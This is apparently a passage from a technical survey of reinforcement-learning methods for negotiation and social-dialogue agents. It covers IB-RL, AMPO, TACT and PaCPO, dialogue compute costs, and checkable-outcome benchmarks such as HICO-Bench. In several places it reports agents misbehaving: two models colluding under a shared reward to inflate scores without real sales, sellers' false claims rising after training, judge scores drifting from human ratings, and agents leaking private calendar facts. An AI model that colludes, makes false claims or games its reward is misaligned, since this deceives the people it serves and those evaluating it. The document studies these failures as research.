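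In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this loss the static-counterpart mismatch and show that it equals the covariance between a conversation's reward and how unlikely other partners are to produce that conversation. A policy does worse with new partners exactly when its best results depend on replies that those partners rarely give.

Self-play, as in OMAR, trains the policy with a partner that improves along with it. Because both sides share the same parameters, an update for the seller also changes the buyer, and the two can learn behavior that works only with each other.

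#### IB-RL: two models that learn separately

IB-RL (isolated bilateral reinforcement learning) trains two separate models together. The models take part in the same conversations, but each has its own reward and learns only from its own words. GRPO works here because it compares one role's results across several conversations about the same scenario, so it never averages the seller's result with the buyer's.

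Training two models at once is unstable because each has a partner that keeps changing. In 30 per cent of training steps, one of the models therefore talks to an earlier version of its partner. The two models are also set to learn at different speeds. In a run without either measure, the reward collapsed after about 25 of 90 planned steps, and the policy began producing repetitive phrases.

Wang and colleagues tested IB-RL on the *Deal or No Deal?* task of dividing books, hats and balls. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B reached an agreement after different kinds of training. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are larger language models.

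| Trained with | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| IB-RL, first model | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| IB-RL, second model | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The policy trained with a frozen Qwen clearly shows the mismatch, as its agreement rate fell by 30 points with DeepSeek. The policy trained with DeepSeek does not show it, as it did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which was absent from its training, than with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues cite this policy's collapse against a copy of itself as evidence of overfitting, but two equally stubborn negotiators may fail to agree for other reasons. The IB-RL models also lost about 26 points in that test, so joint training did not remove habits that suited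 their partner.

IB-RL still performed best with the unfamiliar GLM-5.2, and it did not do so by conceding too much. If failed negotiations count as zero, the two IB-RL models won 56 and 63 per cent of what all the items were worth to them, while the policy that trained with DeepSeek won 52 per cent.

The second task was selling cars by telephone. The seller tries to get the customer's permission to stay in touch on WeChat, a messaging service, without knowing the customer's private concerns. GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, three times each. The seller trained with IB-RL succeeded at least once with 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 84.6 per cent for the best seller trained with a frozen partner. Per conversation, the success rates work out at 59 and 53 per cent. IB-RL rewarded its customer model for behaving realistically rather than for refusing, but the model still became harder to persuade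 during training. The seller's rate of false claims rose from 2.5 per cent after cloning to 8.5 per cent after IB-RL and 9.9 per cent after training with frozen DeepSeek.

A seller that trained with three different frozen models for variety succeeded at least once with only 64.2 per cent of customers, barely more than the cloned model's 62.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the policy learned from one partner interfered with what it learned from the others. The policy may also have needed more training, since each partner supplied only a third of the conversations.

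The results depended on keeping the two learners separate. When both models received the same reward, they colluded by settling into patterns that raised their shared score without producing real sales, and success with the GPT-5.5 customers fell to 38.0 per cent. When the models had separate rewards but GRPO averaged the results of both roles together, success fell less, to 78.8 per cent. This drop supports the objection in OMAR to comparing participants with one another. Wang and colleagues had people read the transcripts to check the results, but have not yet tested the sellers with human customers.

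## What a growing dialogue history costs

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so before each utterance the agent's program resends the agent's private information, the scenario and everything both sides have said. The model therefore processes far more text than it generates, and the difference grows with every turn.

Suppose an agent's private context takes 500 tokens, every utterance takes 50, and the agent speaks first in a 20-turn conversation. Its first prompt has 500 tokens. The second has 600, because two utterances have joined the history, and the tenth has 1,400. Altogether the agent reads 9,500 tokens to write 500. An agent that speaks n times, with a private context of P tokens and utterances of u tokens, reads

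nP + n(n − 1)u

tokens. The second term is the history, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

| Turns | Tokens per utterance | Tokens written | Private context read | History read | Total read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 | 29,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 23,000 |

Doubling the number of turns doubles the tokens the agent writes and triples the tokens it reads. A simulated partner reads slightly more than the agent, 10,000 tokens in the first case, because it speaks second and always has one more utterance to read.

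### Reading, remembering and waiting

These counts don't convert directly into time or money. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates its reply one token at a time, so processing a prompt token usually takes much less time than generating a reply token.

Attention compares each token with those before it, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the context's length. For a model with 7 billion parameters, attention is only a few per cent of the total computation at 1,400 tokens, but a large part of it at tens of thousands. Memory becomes a limit sooner. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the context. For each token, each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers stores four keys and four values, each consisting of 128 two-byte numbers. This takes about 57 kilobytes per token, or 80 megabytes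 for a context of 1,400 tokens. A trainer running 256 such conversations at once needs 20 gigabytes just for the keys and values.

Token counts do not measure the time agents spend waiting for each other. The seller cannot write turn 3 until the buyer has written turn 2, so a 20-turn conversation needs 20 generations in a row. Running many conversations in parallel keeps the processors busy, but the batch still takes as long as its slowest conversation.

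The judge also has to process the dialogue. AMPO's judge has 72 billion parameters, so it needs about ten times as much computation per token as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

### What a cache can reuse

The program can avoid most of the repeated reading by keeping the keys and values from the previous turn, so the model only has to process what is new. In the first example, the agent reads its private context once and then nine utterances from its partner, since it already has the keys and values for its own. It therefore reads 950 tokens instead of 9,500. With 40 turns, it reads 1,450 instead of 29,000. When all utterances are equally long, caching divides the number of tokens read by exactly the number of times the agent speaks.

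A cache can be reused only up to the first token that changes, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues publish for AMPO, the current turn number comes before the dialogue. An agent using this format in a live conversation would have to reprocess the whole history at every turn, which in the example means about 5,000 tokens instead of 950. Moving the turn number to the end of the prompt would avoid this.

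For the same reason, the two sides of a conversation cannot share a cached history if their private information comes first. The words "I could do $1.85" are the same for both, but the seller's model processes them after "your limit is $1.60" and the buyer's after "your limit is $1.80", so the stored values differ. Giving the buyer the seller's cache would be inaccurate and could also leak information about the seller's limit.

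Putting the shared dialogue first and the private information last would let the agents share a cache, but each agent would have to process its 500 private tokens again at every turn. In the 20-turn example, the two agents together would process 10,950 tokens, compared with 1,950 using separate caches. Sharing is worthwhile only when the dialogue is much longer than the private information.

Training can also process the same context repeatedly. A trainer can put a whole conversation through the model as one sequence of 1,450 tokens and train it only on the agent's utterances. If the trainer instead splits the conversation into ten samples, each with its full context, the model has to process 10,000 tokens for the same ten utterances. The cache from the conversation helps little because the update needs gradients and each update makes the cached values out of date.

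### What single-turn training saves

Suppose a trainer wants 160 utterances to learn from. Single-turn training can take ten stored contexts from different conversations, one for each of the agent's turns, and sample 16 replies to each. Whole-conversation training can play 16 conversations in which the policy speaks ten times. With the token counts from the first example, and caching during generation, the bills are:

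| | Single turns | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Partner utterances to generate | 0 | 160 |
| Generations that have to wait for one another | 1 | 20 |
| Prompt tokens read by policy and partner | 9,500 | 31,200 |
| Tokens processed in the update | 160,000 | 23,200 |
| Judge calls | 160 | 16 |

Single-turn training avoids generating the partner's replies and waiting for them. Every context still includes the full history, and the update usually processes that history 16 times because most training code gives each reply its own copy. Each reply also needs a judge call, and someone has to generate the stored conversations first.

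The last two rows depend on the design. Whole-conversation training also needs 160 judge calls if it scores every turn, as SocialRL does. If the policy reasons before each utterance and then discards the reasoning, a single sequence no longer matches the policy's input at each turn. The trainer then has to split the conversation, which brings the update to at least 160,000 tokens as well.

AMPO's judge calls are also hard to cache completely because the judge's prompt puts the dialogue before the instructions and both agents' goals. For 16 replies to one context, a cache can reuse the dialogue up to the reply, but the judge has to process the instructions and goals 16 times. Wang and colleagues do not measure how much they save compared with training on whole conversations.

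*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* reports token counts. Its training method, PaCPO, prompts the policy after each of its turns for a tentative plan, which is the agreement it would record if the conversation ended there. Over 384 conversations, the policy generated 1,869 plans using 2,024,795 input tokens and 57,405 output tokens, an average of 1,083 input tokens and 31 output tokens per plan.

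PaCPO generated 12.5 per cent more output tokens than PPO. The increase in input tokens was larger, but the input count includes the full length of every request, so a cache could have avoided much of the processing. Neither count includes the judge's tokens or the policy updates. PaCPO also made 603 scoring and annotation attempts with its local judge, compared with 391 for PPO.

### AMPO: deciding how much to reason

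A policy that reasons before each reply can generate ten times as much text as the reply contains. To limit this, AMPO has the policy begin each turn with a marker for one of four modes of reasoning. The last column below shows how much text Qwen2.5-7B generated when Wang and colleagues trained it on each mode alone.

| Mode | Written before the utterance | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 101 |
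| 2 | The partner's intention, a suitable style and a draft | 572 |
| 3 | Also a review of the history, the goal, the current situation and one strategy | 736 |
| 4 | As in mode 3, but with several strategies, the likely result of each and a combination of them | 972 |

Under plain GRPO, the policy used mode 4 more and more until it almost stopped using the other three. AMPO adds a second advantage, which compares modes instead of single replies. It averages the rewards of the replies in each mode, then normalises these averages as GRPO normalises single rewards. If the four modes average 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. AMPO adds the mode's advantage to each reply's own.

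If all the rewards are equal, length decides. The advantage is then

−tanh((average length of the mode − mean of these averages) / their standard deviation),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Modes averaging 50, 350, 650 and 950 tokens get +0.87, +0.42, −0.42 and −0.87. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, while AMPO learns to reason less.

Wang and colleagues say this rule applies when the modes have similar rewards, but their formula requires all 16 rewards to be identical. Identical rewards are less rare than they might seem, because the judge gives whole-number scores and many late utterances leave the score unchanged. Still, a single reply with a slightly different reward switches off the length rule, even if the difference is noise.

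A separate factor controls the length of the utterance itself, excluding the reasoning. For an utterance of ℓ tokens it is

(clip((250 − ℓ) / 75, −1, 1) + 1) / 2,

where clip cuts off values below −1 and above 1. The factor is 1 at 175 tokens or fewer, 0.5 at 250, and 0 at 325 or more, and it multiplies the reward for progress. The paper calls 250 the target length, but an utterance of that length loses half its reward. A 250-token reply with a progress reward of 0.75 ends up with 0.375, less than the 0.5 for a short reply that achieves nothing.

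Qwen2.5-7B trained using AMPO, with both the length factor and the comparison of modes, wrote 647 tokens per turn. With GRPO, which used the same length factor but didn't compare modes, it wrote 905. Without the length factor, these figures rose to 1,617 for AMPO and 1,705 for GRPO, and AMPO's goal score on the hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.56. The length factor ignores reasoning, but its effect is large partly because modes 2 to 4 include a draft of the reply, so a shorter reply also means a shorter draft.

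The paper's headline reduction of 32.8 per cent is for Llama3.1-8B, which went from 865 tokens to 581. For Qwen the reduction is 28.5 per cent. Other methods use fewer tokens but score lower. O1-Pruner, a method from mathematical reasoning, brought Llama down to 162 tokens per turn with a score of 7.49 on the hard tasks, compared with 8.06 for AMPO.

AMPO removes the agent's reasoning from the dialogue history, so the partner never sees it and the policy's next prompt contains only what both sides said. If about 100 of the 647 tokens are the utterance, keeping the rest would add some 4,900 tokens to the agent's context by its tenth turn, and AMPO limits prompts to 6,144 tokens. But without the earlier reasoning, a seller who worked out at turn 3 that the buyer can probably pay $1.80 has to work it out again at turn 5. The model also has to process its last utterance again, because the cached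 computation for that utterance depended on the reasoning that was removed.

### TACT: counting words over the whole conversation

AMPO's length factor looks at one utterance, but a reply that is too short can prompt a question and cost two more turns. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, therefore measure the tokens an agent uses over a whole conversation. Their method, TACT (teacher-assisted communication training), trains Qwen3.5-4B with the help of the larger Qwen3.5-27B:

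1. The small model holds conversations with a copy of itself.
2. For each utterance by one of the agents, the large model proposes two revisions. One expresses the same thing in fewer words, and the other may change the strategy.
3. The partner replies once to the original and once to each revision.
4. TACT measures how much each exchange raises the probability that the small model assigns to the text of the agent's own goal. Both revisions have to raise it. The first must also be shorter than the original, and the second must raise the probability more than the original did. If both qualify, TACT chooses the one with the larger gain per token.
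5. The large model sees the chosen revision and calculates how probable it finds each token of the original utterance. Training makes the tokens it finds more probable than the small model did more likely, and the others less likely.

In step 4, the gain is the change in the average log probability per token. If a 40-token rewording gains 0.016 and a 70-token change of strategy gains 0.035, the ratios of gain to length are 0.0004 and 0.0005, so TACT chooses the longer revision.

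The results below are for all 450 SOTOPIA tasks, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Tokens are those of the tested agent only.

| Model | Goal score | Tokens per conversation | Turns by both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Qwen3.5-4B | 4.33 (3.90–4.77) | 300 (283–319) | 13.1 |
| The same with a prompt to be concise | 4.69 (4.20–5.19) | 235 (222–248) | 13.0 |
| TACT | 5.61 (5.13–6.09) | 281 (264–297) | 14.2 |
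| Cloning and SDPO | 5.28 (4.77–5.79) | 436 (381–523) | 14.4 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | 4.79 (4.36–5.23) | 1,104 (1,056–1,152) | 16.9 |

SOTOPIA-RL used more than three times as many tokens as the initial model, and the intervals for their goal scores overlap. On the hard tasks, SOTOPIA-RL scored lower, 3.00 against 3.46. The comparison cannot show whether SOTOPIA-RL learned to talk more without achieving much more, because it was not trained from that initial model. It was built on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and larger model that also divides text into tokens differently. Yu and colleagues' own word counts suggest that reinforcement learning roughly doubled the length of SOTOPIA-RL's utterances.

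The test conditions also differ. The partner here was the initial Qwen3.5-4B and the judge was DeepSeek-v4-pro, whereas SOTOPIA-RL scored 7.81 on the hard tasks in conversations with its own cloned predecessor. Scores also depend on the judge. Kimi K2.6 gave the initial model 3.08 for the same conversations that DeepSeek scored 4.33.

TACT's advantage is mostly in goal scores. It used about 20 fewer tokens per conversation than the initial model but took one more turn, and every extra turn means more waiting and rereading the history. The prompt to be concise saved 65 tokens without any training. When Gong and colleagues let each trained model talk to itself, TACT used 314 tokens, while a version that learned from the large model without any revisions used 253.

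Step 4's contribution is also uncertain. Gong and colleagues tested it by continuing conversations to the end from both the original and the revised utterances. When a revision raised the goal's probability more than the original utterance did, the final score improved by 0.15 points on average. But over all 351 comparisons, the size of the gain in probability barely correlated with the change in score (0.03), and TACT's choices did no better than random choices among the revisions that qualified. A model trained with random choices did score lower in the main test, 5.05 against TACT's 5.61, but it was tested only at the end of training, while TACT's result comes from a selected checkpoint.

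Training on the shorter conversations also takes a lot of computation. The large model wrote 13,248 revisions for 6,725 utterances. Most revisions needed a partner's reply and a score, but only 2,970 were used in an update.

### Shortening the history

An agent can also send the model less history by dropping old turns, replacing them with a summary or learning to write its own notes. This saves little computation within one short conversation. If the agent in the first example wrote a 150-token summary before every utterance except its first, it would write 1,350 tokens of summaries, whereas with a cache it would need to read only 450 tokens to process the partner's utterances in full. Each new summary would also invalidate the cache from that point on.

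Summaries become worthwhile over many conversations. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) puts the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row, each with new private goals. In one version, the agents received the full record of every earlier episode. In the other, they received a 200 to 300 word summary of each, covering what happened, which negotiation techniques had worked and what the agent had learned about the other character. If a full episode takes 1,500 tokens, the 40th starts with 58,500 tokens of history in the first version and roughly 10,000 to 16,000 in the second.

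When models were given the complete record of earlier episodes, goal scores and believability declined over the episodes for every model tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. The models sometimes confused the current episode with an earlier one or took on the other character's personality. People did consistently well. Giving the models summaries instead improved their results considerably, so a long history can hurt performance even when there is enough compute to process it.

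The test itself may cause some of the decline. Some scenarios repeat, such as asking the same person to donate to one charity after another, and someone who has already given is harder to persuade. The believability scoring is also strict. The judge, GPT-4, had overlooked problems in later episodes, so Goel and Zhu gave it a checklist of eight failures and took off five points for each, which means two failures reduce any score to zero.

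Even with summaries, the agents' goal scores dropped significantly in harder scenarios, which were written by hand so that success depended on remembering earlier episodes. The agents stayed in character, but the best of them still scored well below people on reaching their goals. Such a drop can mean that the summary left out the decisive fact or that the model failed to use it.

Bargaining makes the first problem likely, because a note that the buyer offered $1.65 does not show whether the offer was a concession or a retreat. A summary can also record a claim as fact. The buyer's "I can't go over $1.60" may become "the buyer's limit is $1.60", and a seller who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt it.

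The agents in this benchmark summarised according to a fixed prompt. Reinforcement learning could teach a policy what to keep, but a note about the buyer's last offer helps only in a later turn or conversation. Rewarding the note therefore raises the same credit-assignment problem as rewarding an early question.

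## Checking agreements against private facts

Most of the rewards described so far are a language model's rating of a conversation, but a program can check some agreements without one. At the apple stall, a deal works if both sides have the same price in mind and it lies between the seller's limit of $1.60 and the buyer's limit of $1.80. Suppose the two chat warmly and settle on $1.58. A language-model judge might give the seller a high goal score because she got the sale she wanted, even though the price is below her limit. Whoever wrote the simulation knows both limits, so a program can compare them with the price. The program also gives the same result for the same price however long the policy trains, whereas Wang and colleagues found in SOTOPIA-π that as training raised the judge's scores, they moved further from people's scores.

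### Maya's client pitch

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces HICO-Bench (hidden information and checkable outcomes), a benchmark built around such checks. In its main example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Both see in the public context that Maya is due to give the pitch at 10 a.m. and that Leo may stand in for her only if she can't be there. Each also has a private role card, and Maya's states whether she can attend and what help she wants. Leo's reply "Don't worry, I'll take over" would sound kind, but the plan would be wrong if Maya can attend and only wants someone to review her budget slide.

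When the conversation ends, Maya and Leo each fill in a form with the plan they think they agreed on, without seeing the other's form. A program then checks feasibility, which has three conditions:

- The two records match.
- They give the right kind of outcome, which is an agreement, a refusal if no plan suits both sides, or a referral if someone outside the conversation has to approve.
- The terms respect both sides' private conditions. Any plan that does so passes.

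A feasible record can still misrepresent the conversation. For example, both forms may name Maya as presenter although Leo promised to take over. A language-model judge therefore checks integrity, and fails a conversation if a factual error goes uncorrected (such as a speaker claiming authority they don't have), the speakers repeat themselves without making progress, the record contradicts what they said, or form-filling text appears in the dialogue. A conversation that passes both the feasibility and integrity checks is a verified success.

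Each of the 180 scenarios has two versions that differ in one private fact and have no correct plan in common. For example, in one version Maya can attend, so she presents and Leo reviews the slide. In the other she cannot, so Leo presents. An agent that always makes the same offer therefore fails at least half the time. If each scenario had only one version, an agent that always offers to take over could score well by luck, and training could teach it to always make that offer.

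### Thirteen models

Kang and colleagues tested thirteen models on 240 tasks each, covering both versions of 60 scenarios with the model in each role. The partner was always an untrained Qwen3-8B. The table shows six of the models, and its last column covers only conversations with a goal score of at least 8 out of 10.

| Model | Goal score | Feasible | Integrity | Verified success | Failed despite a high goal score |
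|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 63.3% | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% | 46.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 73.8% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 16.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest success rate of the thirteen models, and Qwen3-8B had the lowest. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal score than Gemini, but its verified success was 30 points lower.

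Across all thirteen models, 1,010 of the 2,806 conversations with a goal score of at least 8 (36 per cent) failed verification. About 72 per cent of the lower-scoring conversations failed, so the score is somewhat informative. But 90 per cent of all conversations scored at least 8, so a high score does little to distinguish one from another.

The same language model, Qwen3.8-Max, judged both integrity and the goal score, so part of the gap is a disagreement between its own two verdicts. Over all conversations, 29 per cent failed the program's check, and another 11 per cent passed it but failed on integrity alone. The program by itself would still have found many bad plans in well-rated conversations, though fewer than the headline figure includes.

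Judges do much better when the transcript shows the result. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 social games, such as Werewolves, in which the rules decide who wins. They compared pairs of players who had finished the same game with different results. A judge that could read the outcome in the transcript scored the players on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. It gave the player with the better result the higher score in 92.5 per cent of pairs, with ties counted as half. Without the goal dimension, agreement fell to 81 per cent. Nobody in Maya's conversation announces whether the plan fits both role cards, so a judge has to work that out.

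Hidden facts are only part of what makes HICO-Bench hard. In a small test on 12 scenarios, Qwen3-8B and its partner recorded a feasible plan in 10 per cent of tasks without talking and in 60 per cent after a conversation. When they could also read each other's cards, and so see every fact, the figure was 73 per cent, which still left more than a quarter of tasks without a feasible plan.

### PaCPO: comparing plans across versions

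The same checks can supply a reward. Kang and colleagues give each training conversation

R = 0.8F + 0.2I,

where F is 1 for a feasible plan, I is 1 for a conversation with integrity, and both are otherwise 0. This reward arrives only at the end. Other methods divide a final score by hindsight or Shapley values, but PaCPO (paired-credit policy optimization) uses the two versions of the scenario to find the turns that mattered:

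1. **Play both versions.** The policy plays the same role in each version with a frozen partner. The two conversations can differ in wording and length.
2. **Ask for a tentative plan.** After each of its turns, the policy states the plan it would record at that point, outside the dialogue history.
3. **Check both plans in both versions.** The program sets Mᵢⱼ to 1 if the plan from version j fits the private facts of version i, and to 0 if it does not.
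4. **Wait for disclosure.** The comparison counts only once the differing fact is available to the policy in both conversations, either on its own card or because the partner has disclosed it. A separate language model marks the turn at which the partner did so.
5. **Spread the reward.** The policy gets part of the final reward early, at the turns that improved its tentative plan.

Suppose the policy plays Leo. On his first turn he asks whether Maya can attend. He does not know yet, so in both versions his tentative plan is to present himself. Maya answers, and on his second turn Leo proposes the right plan in each version. The four checks now give:

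| | Plan from the version where she can attend | Plan from the version where she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Fits if she can attend | 1 | 0 |
| Fits if she cannot | 0 | 1 |

The paired credit of version i is

dᵢ = Mᵢᵢ − Mᵢⱼ,

where j is the other version. It is 1 − 0 = 1 in both rows. If Leo still planned to present in both versions, the two entries in each row would be equal and the credit would be zero. If he had the plans the wrong way round, it would be −1.

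PaCPO then calculates a potential, a running value for how good the tentative plan is:

Φᵢ = 0.25Mᵢᵢ + 0.10dᵢ.

After Leo's second turn it is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 in both versions. After his first turn, the paired credit was still switched off, so the potential was 0 if Maya could attend and 0.25 if she could not, because his uninformed plan happened to fit that version. It is zero by definition at the start and once he has submitted his record. Each turn's reward is its original reward plus the change in potential. If both conversations end in a verified success, R is 1 and the rewards are:

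| Leo's turn | Reward if she can attend | Reward if she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she can attend | 0 | 0.25 |
| Proposes the right plan | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Records the plan | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The total is always R, because every potential is added once and subtracted once. If Leo proposed the right plan and then recorded a wrong one that contradicted the conversation, R would be 0 and the last turn would get −0.35. The policy therefore cannot raise its total by collecting credit for good tentative plans, as it could if rewards added up over the turns. Ng, Harada and Russell proved more generally in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding the difference in a potential between successive states never changes which policy is best. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the problem, additions of any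 other form can change the best policy.

If the total reward stays the same, the benefit has to come from when the rewards arrive. PPO passes each reward back through the tokens before it, and here the weight shrinks by 5 per cent per token. A reward that arrives 60 tokens later reaches a token at less than a twentieth of its size, and the value model has to supply the rest, so giving the reward earlier reduces the dependence on that model.

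However, the policy states its plan right after its own turn, before the partner replies. The credit for Maya's answer therefore comes one turn late, on Leo's next turn, and PPO has to propagate it back to his question.

### How large is the gain?

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations with each method. Cloning used 209 conversations from a stronger model.

| Training | Feasible | Integrity | Verified success | Successes in 240 tasks | Goal score |
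|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 49 | 7.47 |
| PPO | 50.0% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 60 | 7.58 |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 31.3% | 26.3% | 63 | 7.83 |
| PaCPO | 52.9% | 35.4% | 28.3% | 68 | 7.83 |
| Cloning | 46.3% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 62 | 7.35 |
| Cloning, then PaCPO | 48.8% | 36.3% | 31.7% | 76 | 7.29 |

PaCPO succeeded on 19 more tasks than the untrained model, 8 more than PPO and 5 more than GRPO. If the tasks were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points from chance alone. The gain over the untrained model is about twice that, so the training probably helped. The leads over PPO and GRPO, 3.3 and 2.1 points, could easily be due to chance. Each method was also trained only once, and GRPO was trained on half as many scenarios as PaCPO.

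The ablations have the same weakness. PaCPO solved 63 tasks when it compared two plans from the same version, 63 when the credit went to randomly chosen turns, and 62 when the comparison counted before disclosure. All three results are in the direction the theory predicts, but each is a difference of only five or six tasks.

PaCPO produced 8 more feasible plans and 23 more conversations with integrity than the untrained model, although feasibility has four times the weight in the reward. In one scenario, Finley and Harper have to share a table, and the times when they can use it are four minutes apart. The untrained model said these times overlapped, and its partner accepted the mistake. The PaCPO model pointed out the gap. Both pairs then filled in the same feasible records, so only the integrity check distinguished the two conversations.

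The pass rate on that check depends on which model is the judge. When Kimi-K3 judged 240 of the same outputs, it passed 40 per cent, while Qwen3.8-Max passed 30 per cent. Kimi-K3 passed everything that Qwen3.8-Max passed, so the two differ mainly in strictness. In a review of 48 conversations, two human experts agreed with the program on every plan, but with the judge on only 82 per cent of its integrity decisions. When asked which model helped its partner more, the experts chose PaCPO in 8 of 24 pairs and the untrained model in 5, and found neither adequate in another 8.

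The gains also varied with what the two sides had to agree on. Each row of this table covers 40 tasks.

| Kind of task | What the program requires | Untrained | PPO | PaCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a bill | Shares add up and respect both limits | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Authorisation | Approval within the speaker's authority, otherwise a referral | 37.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Quantities | A number in both sides' ranges | 30.0% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
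| Joint scheduling | A slot when both are free | 10.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Sharing equipment | Bookings that do not overlap | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Topics to discuss | The required topics, all of them permitted | 25.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Quantities account for 9 of PaCPO's 19 additional successes. Scheduling remained difficult, and the paired comparison often provided no useful training signal there because the tentative plans for both versions were wrong. In bill-splitting, PaCPO's plans were feasible in 77.5 per cent of tasks, but most of the conversations failed on integrity.

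The modest gains may reflect how little training the models received. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with ordinary PPO for up to 200 updates, in batches of 144. (Their method is also called SocialRL but is unrelated to the one described earlier.) One of their tasks, adapted from Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, is to arrange a meeting for a user with private preferences. The only reward comes at the end and ranges from 0 for the free slot the user likes least to 1 for the one the user likes best. The average score rose from 0.301 to 0.540. HICO-Bench uses a different scale, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared, but a model can evidently learn a lot from a checkable final reward without credit for single turns. It is unclear whether PaCPO would keep its small lead over PPO in a run of that length.

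### Other partners and other tasks

When each HICO-Bench model talked to a copy of itself, verified success over three repeats averaged 21.9 per cent for the untrained model, 27.2 per cent for PPO and 28.3 per cent for PaCPO. Results varied by about 2 points between repeats, so the trained models still beat the untrained one with this different partner, but PPO and PaCPO performed about the same. Without further training, PaCPO also had the highest goal scores on 70 SOTOPIA tasks, both with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o as partner.

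Kang and colleagues also applied PaCPO to two older dialogue collections, training a separate model for each. In one of them, MultiWOZ, an assistant has to find out what a visitor wants and recommend a suitable hotel or restaurant. The model trained with PaCPO succeeded in 81.2 per cent of 154 conversations and the untrained model in 79.9 per cent, a difference of two conversations.

In CaSiNo, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. The untrained model reached an agreement in 36.0 per cent of 86 conversations, GRPO in 53.5 per cent, PPO in 60.5 per cent and PaCPO in 64.0 per cent. A second measure multiplies the two campers' gains over walking away and divides the result by the highest product possible, scoring zero if there is no deal. PaCPO raised this score from 27.4 to 49.4 per cent. Dividing this score by the agreement rate gives the average quality of the deals reached,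 which was 76 per cent before training and 77 per cent after, so PaCPO produced more agreements but not noticeably better ones.

### Which social goals can a program check?

A program can check an outcome if the agents can write it down, the private facts it depends on are fixed before they start talking, and a rule connects those facts to the outcome. Dividing costs, booking rooms and approving requests qualify. So do group decisions in which each member knows part of the evidence and only the combined evidence identifies the right option. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) has 65 tasks of this kind, five of them adapted from experiments with people.

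An agreement can pass such a check and still be a poor one. At the apple stall, $1.61 and $1.79 are both within the limits, but the lower price is better for the buyer. Microsoft therefore scores each outcome by where it falls between the best and the worst that both sides could accept. The models it tested booked nearly every meeting, but often at a poor time for the user. Luck can also produce a good outcome, so a second score compares each of the agent's actions with what a competent representative would do, as defined by a fixed procedure. GPT-4.1 scored at least 0.5 on both in 63 per cent of calendar tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash in 90 per cent.

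*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to five agents, each with a private calendar, who arrange a series of meetings. The agents talk, and then each writes the meeting into its own calendar. A solver with access to all the calendars computes the schedule that disrupts existing plans least. When moving some plans was more disruptive than moving others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both scheduled about 77 per cent of their meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini caused 1.49 units of avoidable disruption per game, compared with 0.24 for Llama.

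An agent could also pass these checks by disclosing its whole calendar. Zou and colleagues measure this leakage separately by asking the agents after each round what they believe about one another's slots and measuring how far those beliefs have moved towards the truth. In the same setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro scheduled 84 per cent of its meetings, more than Llama, but leaked over four times as much as Llama did. HICO-Bench's checks do not penalise disclosure, so its reward gives an agent no reason to withhold facts the plan does not need.

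Other social goals can't be checked against a private fact. When two friends share a blanket, a program can record who gets it, but not whether they are still on good terms. Microsoft's researchers say that drafting sensitive messages and handling tensions in a team may not have a clear range of acceptable outcomes. Persuasion is difficult to check because it aims to change what the other side wants. A program can record how much someone agreed to donate, but no fact on a role card determines whether that amount is correct.

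The word "verifiable" sometimes covers these cases too. *RLVER* (2025) trains empathetic agents with a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The simulator updates the score by a set procedure, so the policy has a consistent target. But the score is the simulator's estimate of how a person would feel, and there is no independent fact to check it against.

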